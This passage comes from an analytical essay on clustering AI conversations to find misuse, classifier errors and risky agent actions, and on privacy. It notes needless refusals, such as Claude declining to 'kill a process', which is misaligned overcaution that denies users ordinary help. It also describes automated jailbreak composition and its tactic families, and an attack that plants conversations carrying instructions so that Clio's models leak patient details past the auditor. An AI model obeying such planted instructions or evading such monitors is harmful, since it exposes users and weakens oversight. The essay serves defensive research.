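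| Programming questions related to security or networking | False alarm | Several clusters wrongly flagged |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game | False alarm | Often flagged |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | False alarm | Too many flags for a harmless subject |
| Translating sexually explicit text | Miss | Often not flagged |
| Writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence | Miss | 60% flagged |
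| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Miss | 31% flagged |

All of these are corrections to classifiers. Clustering makes the errors easier to find because they share a subject. If the classifiers had wrongly flagged 1% of the sample, there would be 5,000 false alarms, and someone reading 20 of them might see only one about Dungeons & Dragons and take it for an accident. A cluster about the game suggests a cause and a remedy, which is to train the classifier on harmless examples of the same kind. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how the flag rates changed after any such correction.

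The flag rates for the two fiction clusters are hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations violated the policy. In the role-play cluster, the classifiers left 69% of conversations unflagged. If every conversation violated the policy, they missed 69% of the violations. If only 40% did, and every flag was correct, they missed 9 of every 40 violations, or about 23%. A miss also doesn't mean the user got what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

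Clusters can also lie off the line when the classifier has made no mistakes. Suppose every conversation in one cluster scores 3, while half of those in another score 1 and half score 5. Both clusters have a mean of 3, but a classifier that correctly flags only conversations scoring 4 or 5 would flag none of the first and half of the second. Someone has to look at the distribution of scores, or read examples, before changing the classifier.

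For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as correct, partly because it agreed well with human raters. But the comparison can't find hazards that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Claude would probably have given the keyword requests a score of 1, and the classifiers were unlikely to flag them, so the spammers' cluster would have shown little disagreement, like thousands of harmless ones.

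Clusters can also reveal errors in how Claude responds. ZenML, which makes software for machine-learning teams, reports in *Building a privacy preserving LLM usage analytics system* that Clio helped find needless refusals, such as Claude declining to help "kill a process" on a computer, and cases where Claude translated harmful text it would have refused to write.

ZenML also reports that Clio surfaced conversations with people in extreme personal crisis, which don't fit a division into policy violations and everything else. Anthropic already knew that such conversations occurred, since Clio's scale for the concern score gives possible self-harm as an example of a 4. The new information was probably how common they were or what people in crisis asked for.

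### Later threat reports and the actions of agents

Anthropic's later misuse reports make it hard to isolate what clustering contributed. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers together with helping the company detect, investigate and ban the accounts behind the misuse. One case was an operation that ran influence networks for several clients across platforms. Tamkin and colleagues had already named disinformation campaigns as a risk, so the operation was a new instance of a known hazard, though perhaps an unusually well-organized one.

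Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. Its account of a Russia-linked espionage operation describes the tools the group built and the more than 20 organizations it targeted, but not how staff first noticed the group. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or novel, so they are a poor guide to what a typical cluster of misuse contains.

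Clustering can also group the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to run code, send messages or operate equipment. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 random actions from the company's API for risk and for autonomy, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the ratings. These are the clusters that it lists as examples of high risk:

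| Cluster of actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code in software to steal the keys that give access to online services | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites and applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

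The cluster about stolen keys looks most like an attack, but Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts are tests of AI systems. Anthropic can't confirm this from the analysis, which treats every action separately and has limited information about the customer's wider system. Another cluster, which the model labeled as red-team work on credential theft, had a mean risk of only 3.3. Claude may have rated those actions lower because the context identified them as a test.

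The other four clusters are more useful for someone extending a list of hazards. An agent can drop a container of sodium or break a website with a faulty fix without anyone intending harm. A taxonomy built around misuse would have no place for these actions, and a screener that looked for bad intentions would remove them. Anthropic asked how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong, which allowed accidents and attacks to appear in the same table. Accidents aren't a new category to safety researchers, but they would be a real addition to a list drawn up from chatbot conversations.

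Anthropic reports that most of the actions were low-risk and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A random sample of actions gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Judging actions in isolation could also hide harm that builds up over a series of ordinary steps, as with the click farm.

### What outside researchers can see

Anthropic now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights" and has let outside groups choose the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes runs for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates advanced AI models. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations.

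Some of the clusters described violations of Anthropic's policies. The company shared most of these but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, so an outside group could learn much more about which harms people attempt than about their tactics. Anthropic reviewed the outputs for privacy, safety and quality, and redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These figures cover all the reasons for removal, so they don't show how many clusters concerned misuse. They also exclude one question that Anthropic dropped from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had led to misleading descriptions.

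Anthropic also warns the researchers that cluster names sometimes "assume the worst". It attributes this partly to Claude and partly to the prompts, which still slightly favor names that describe harm. In the earlier example of people checking their own phones for spyware, a reader who can't open the conversations couldn't tell that the alarming heading was wrong.

If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and offer no way to answer "nothing", it names a fault every time, however small, and the clusters can make faults look more widespread than they are. Anthropic recommends either adding that option or first selecting conversations with a separate classifier.

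### Clusters of red-team attacks

Red-team attacks need less screening than ordinary traffic, and developers have had public collections of them for several years. In 2022, Anthropic released one written by crowdworkers. WildTeaming, a 2024 project, collected about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics from the internet.

Ordinary chat collections can also contain a lot of informal red-teaming. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, and found more attempts to test the models' limits than on Claude.ai. One large cluster was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". These harms were already familiar, and a team would need to divide the cluster because classifiers for hate speech and sexual content need different examples.

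A more recent analysis, in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), starts from attacks that worked. The attacks come from a system that selects a request and a tactic from the WildTeaming collection and has one model write an attack with them. Another model judges whether the target's answer was unsafe. WildTeaming combined requests and tactics at random, whereas this system learns from each result which combinations are promising. In 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, random combination succeeded 876 times. The new system succeeded 1,552 times when set to favour variety and 4,500 times when set to favour success.

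Zymet and colleagues embedded the requests and tactics from the successful attacks and clustered them with HDBSCAN (minimum cluster size 15). In the setting that favoured variety, they found 14 topic clusters and nine tactic families. The largest topics were mental health (24%), fraud and cybercrime (18%) and medical misinformation (15%). The largest tactic families were fictitious framing (31%), role-playing (27%), obfuscation (22%) and legitimization (9%).

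The collection already stored requests and tactics as separate texts, so each could have its own clusters. This avoids the problem with the eight attacks on forgery and stalking, where one summary had to represent either the subject or the tactic. A team with finished attacks from human testers would first need a model to summarize the subject and the tactic separately.

The 4,500 successes gave 24 topic clusters, which were narrower than the 14 from the smaller set but covered a comparable range of WildTeaming's harm categories, with more weight on medicine and health. The larger number of attacks probably explains part of the increase. A topic that made up 0.5% of the successes would have about eight attacks in the smaller set, too few for a cluster, and about 22 in the larger one. Repetition may also have contributed. The first 300 successes included 294 different requests under the setting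 that favoured variety and 232 under the other.

The clusters match the harm categories well, which suggests that HDBSCAN didn't lose any major subject. A close match was likely, though, because every request came from the collection that those categories describe. The system could find new combinations of requests and tactics, but the topic clusters couldn't reveal a harm missing from the collection. The clusters are better evidence of where Llama-3-70B is vulnerable, though interpreting their shares of the successes requires knowing their shares of the attempts. Mental health accounts for 24% of the successes, but if it also accounted for 24% of the attempts, the model would be no weaker on that subject than on others.

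The cluster names also need checking against the texts. The example that Zymet and colleagues give for "Financial fraud" is a request for details of a named businessman's Bitcoin investments, which is closer to a privacy violation. The embeddings may have placed it there because it mentions money. The appendix doesn't explain how the clusters got their names or describe any of the successful attacks that HDBSCAN left ungrouped. A harm with only 14 successful attacks would be left ungrouped unless its requests were close to those of a larger topic.

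## Rare hazards, minimum cluster sizes and privacy

A cluster's size reflects how many conversations it contains, not how much harm they could cause. A million conversations might include thousands of requests for fake reviews and three from people who want to poison a water supply. The taxonomy would have headings for fake reviews but might have none for poisoning. Tamkin and colleagues don't consider Clio useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", because it only finds patterns that recur across many conversations.

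### Why a few conversations rarely change a name

Clio names a base cluster after Claude has read 50 random summaries from it. If the cluster has $n$ conversations and $m$ of them involve a new harm, the chance that Claude reads at least one of the $m$ is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{50} \Big/ \binom{n}{50}.$$

| Conversations with the new harm | Cluster of 100 | Cluster of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
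| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 30 | 100% | 79% |

Even if Claude reads a statement that mentions the harm, the cluster's name will probably leave it out, because the name has to reflect most of the statements. The two-sentence description has more room, but it also has to summarize the whole group. If the description does mention the harm, that can influence which headings Claude proposes at the next level, but not their final names, which Claude bases on cluster names alone.

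A harm can make up most of a cluster only if the cluster is less than twice as large as the number of conversations about the harm. If 20 conversations are about the harm, the cluster can contain at most 39 conversations. Other pipelines also disfavor small categories, for example through GoalEx's selection step or the five-text minimum in agentic clustering.

### Remedies and their prices

Using more clusters might still not separate the 20 conversations from others, because k-means would use many of the extra clusters to divide common subjects more finely. To bring the average size below 40, Clio would need more than 25,000 clusters for a million conversations. Naming them would cost about $700 at 2024 prices and with the corrected token counts, which a developer could easily afford, but reading the names, at up to ten words each, could take one person almost 17 hours.

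Clustering only texts that a classifier has flagged shortens the list much more. If the classifier flagged 1% of the million conversations, including all 20, those 20 would make up 0.2% of the clustered texts instead of 0.002%. Then 250 clusters would average 40 conversations each, and a person could read the cluster names in ten minutes. But, as with Clio's screener, a classifier that doesn't recognize the new harm removes all 20 conversations before clustering starts. A team could limit this risk by also clustering a sample of the unflagged conversations, though the sample might contain none of the 20.

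Analysts can also colour clusters by concern score. Claude assigns this score to each conversation after reading the whole transcript, so it can reflect a harm that the summary left out. But a few high scores barely change a cluster's mean. The chart that Tamkin and colleagues use to compare concern scores with their classifiers omits clusters with a mean below 1.75 for readability. A cluster in which every score is one or five would need 19% fives to appear.

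Counting the fives would work better, but it would also flag harmless clusters. If Claude gave a 5 to one harmless conversation in 1,000, about 900 of 5,000 clusters with 200 conversations each would contain at least one false alarm. Only about 90 would contain two or more, so requiring two fives would leave a manageable number to check and still flag three poisoning requests in the same cluster. Counting doesn't help if Claude fails to recognize a harm.

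Reviewers can also look for rare hazards among the outliers that HDBSCAN leaves ungrouped, which requires no definition of harm. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many conversations HDBSCAN would leave ungrouped. If it left out 30% of a set of 2,000 attacks, one person could read the 600 summaries, at about 75 words each, in three hours. At the same rates, a million conversations would leave 300,000 summaries, or 1,500 hours of reading. Reading every outlier is therefore realistic for red-team attacks, but on ordinary traffic a team would have to rank them first, perhaps by concern score. Outliers also include typing errors, mixed languages and other oddities, and a rare hazard that resembles a common subject may not be an outlier.

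A simpler change would be to have Claude list any summaries that don't fit the name it has chosen for a cluster. Claude could read every summary in clusters of 50 or fewer, so this would catch even a single strange request. But the resulting note would describe one person's conversation, which Clio's privacy measures are meant to prevent.

### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organization such as a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection.

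1. The summarizing prompt tells the model to leave out personal information and all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The naming model is supposed to leave out private information too. Tamkin and colleagues write that it has an instruction to do so, but the naming prompt in their appendix doesn't contain one.
4. An auditing model reads each cluster's name and description, and Clio removes the clusters that reveal private information.

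The auditor rates text from 1 (identifies an individual or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A 3, for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, is acceptable. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy layers, the auditor gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Almost all the descriptions got a 5.

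The reported sample is 5,000 conversations, although the list of runs gives 25,000 for the privacy test. Either sample would produce fairly few clusters. At an average of 100 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations make 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in them is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. With 25,000 conversations, there would be 250 clusters and the limit would be about 1.2%.

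The test also depends on the auditor. Tamkin and colleagues checked it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, of which 607 contained no private information and 630 contained invented private details, such as names, addresses or financial information, inserted by people and models. It classified 98% correctly, so it made about 25 mistakes. But the auditor is both the last safeguard against leaks and the tool that measures them. If it fails to detect some kind of private detail, the detail gets published and the measured leak rate stays at zero.

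### What the minimum sizes remove

The minimum cluster sizes protect privacy by deleting small clusters, which are where a rare hazard would be easiest to recognize. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish these minimums. If the minimum were 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, about the size of the runs for outside researchers in 2026, Clio could not report a behaviour as its own cluster if it occurred less than once in 5,000 conversations. A fraud that occurs once in 10,000 would contribute 25 conversations. Clio would delete them if k-means put them in their own cluster, and if k-means mixed them with 200 banking questions, it would keep the cluster but give it a name about banking.

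Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts. If one person spent 500 conversations planning an attack, those conversations could form their own cluster, and Clio would discard it.

These minimums will probably rise for research runs. Before releasing the outside researchers' data, Anthropic gave it to a group at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. The group identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic decided that this didn't violate its privacy rules, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. A minimum of 500 conversations would raise the threshold in the example above from one in 5,000 to one in 500.

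When a question has a fixed set of answers, readers can sometimes work out a deleted group by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations. If 70% are rated low for frustration and 29% medium, a reader can infer that the remaining one was rated high. That would reveal that a rare answer exists, but not what happened in the conversation.

Anthropic's safety runs skip the minimum sizes and the audit, so the few staff authorized to read the results can find a group of 20 conversations that a research run would delete, if k-means separated them from the rest. Research runs can also reveal violations, and when they do, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). That data covers only clusters that met the minimum sizes, so the rarest violations can be found only in the safety runs,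 whose output nobody outside the company can check.

Red-team attacks need less privacy protection because the testers wrote them for the developer. A team can set the minimum cluster size to one conversation and keep every cluster.

### Do private details survive?

Two studies in 2026 tested whether minimum cluster sizes and redaction keep private details out of cluster descriptions. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. A simple pipeline represented the conversations by their word frequencies, divided them into 54 clusters with k-means, and described each cluster by quoting representative examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

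Mehta then deleted clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used text patterns to remove identifiers from the remaining descriptions. No planted strings remained, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 deleted clusters had contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and presumably a similar share of the conversations. A minimum size can thus remove many small categories while barely changing the number of conversations covered.

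The zero is limited evidence, because the removal patterns included one for strings like those Mehta had planted. Mehta also warns that such patterns miss identifying descriptions, such as a developer from a named town who posted about a start-up on a certain date. The result doesn't apply directly to Clio, whose models write summaries instead of quoting conversations.

*CLIOPATRA* (March 2026, since revised) tests Clio's design. Researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, one of whom had also worked on *Urania*, built a local copy of Clio and attacked that instead of Anthropic's system. They mixed synthetic medical conversations, each about a patient with one of 47 diseases, into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published cluster descriptions.

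The attacker adds conversations that resemble the patient's, so that k-means groups them together. The added conversations also contain instructions intended to make Clio's models repeat the patient's details. The minimum cluster size gives little protection because the added conversations count towards it.

The researchers tested the attack on 100 patients with each of four model families. Guessing from the known details alone identified the disease in 22% of cases. In one version of the attack, a Claude model interpreted the cluster descriptions and always answered. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only if the description clearly matched the patient.

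| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Patients for whom the cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, which ignored Clio's privacy instructions most often. Claude did best, probably because Anthropic wrote the prompts for it, but even with Claude the attacker could be sure of the disease for about one patient in six.

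Larger samples made the attack much harder. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker answered for 26% of patients when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Every answer was correct, so some patients were still exposed in the largest sample. Anthropic's research runs use even larger samples, which the researchers didn't test.

The auditor performed worst, flagging none of the 163 cluster descriptions, across the four families, from which the cautious attacker had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them a 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and gender are common details. A newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also flagged none. This is compatible with the 98% that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their test descriptions contained details that identify someone on their own. A patient's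 age, gender and symptoms are ordinary details that identify the patient only in combination, and only to somebody who already knows these details about the patient.

### Anthropic's reply

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the overall risk. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filtering of summaries and cluster descriptions, and tighter access to Clio. In an August 2026 appendix, it argues that attackers are unlikely to succeed by planting conversations. Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after a study, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the study was meant to answer. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, and the result would have to pass the auditor and a human reviewer. Anthropic considers this possible,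 but "far out of proportion to the reward".

The October revision of *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial College audit didn't test planted conversations. Anthropic's argument is strongest on sampling. If it sampled one conversation in 100, an attacker would have to plant thousands to get 50 into the sample, and the patient's own conversation would have a 1% chance of being sampled. The argument is weaker on review, because the researchers also designed a version of the attack whose output looks like an ordinary request for help with a paper. With Claude models, that version still gave an answer for 25% of patients. Nobody has published a test of the attack on the live system, so its real success rate is unknown.

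### What a formal guarantee would cost

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a series of filters. It requires an algorithm $M$ to add enough randomness that one conversation can hardly change the output. For any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single conversation, and any set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

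A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. Suppose a heading about poisoning water supplies would appear in one run in 1,000 without one particular conversation. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that conversation can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. A differentially private tree therefore can't reliably reveal a single example of extreme misuse, however good its models are.

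*Urania* applies this idea to a pipeline like Clio's. It clusters the conversations with a differentially private algorithm and adds noise to the keyword counts behind each description. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that uses the method on people's image prompts, notes that this protection doesn't depend on a model redacting every private detail.

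The noise added for privacy is most likely to hide small groups. In the textbook method, a keyword is published only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ at one in 100,000 and one keyword per conversation, the threshold is about 12. A keyword found in three conversations would pass less than once in 10,000 runs, while one found in 20 would almost always pass. With five keywords per conversation, the threshold rises to about 63, and the keyword found in 20 conversations would almost never pass. These settings are illustrative, not Urania's, and the clustering step would also use some of the privacy budget.

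A developer could choose a larger $\varepsilon$ to keep more categories, but the privacy guarantee soon becomes nominal. At $\varepsilon = 25$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 72 billion. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack on a worst-case version of Urania at that setting, and 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise had put unrelated diseases into some descriptions, so the attacker could no longer trust them. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the range was 58% to 100%. Such noise protects patients, but a safety analyst couldn't trust the descriptions either if it inserted a hazard that nobody had asked about.

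The researchers also cite Urania's own finding that it covers substantially fewer topics even with weak privacy settings. The Google study reports that evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to non-private ones, but comparing published descriptions can't reveal the categories that the noise removed. Urania also protects individual conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

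*SHIP* (2026) compares several differentially private methods and notes that they mostly count one attribute at a time. Counting red-team attacks this way would hide which tactics were used for which harms. In the earlier example of eight attacks, a team would learn that four sought forged documents and four concerned stalking, and that four used fiction and four claimed a professional role. The counts would be the same if every forgery attack used fiction and every stalking attack claimed a role.

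Fixed labels are a simpler way to limit leaks. According to *CLIOPATRA*, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations into predefined categories, with up to 333 labels per classifier, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers think rare combinations of labels could still expose people, but that an attacker probably couldn't extract free text. Such a list would protect users better than open-ended descriptions, but any hazard missing from it would be counted under another label or as "other".
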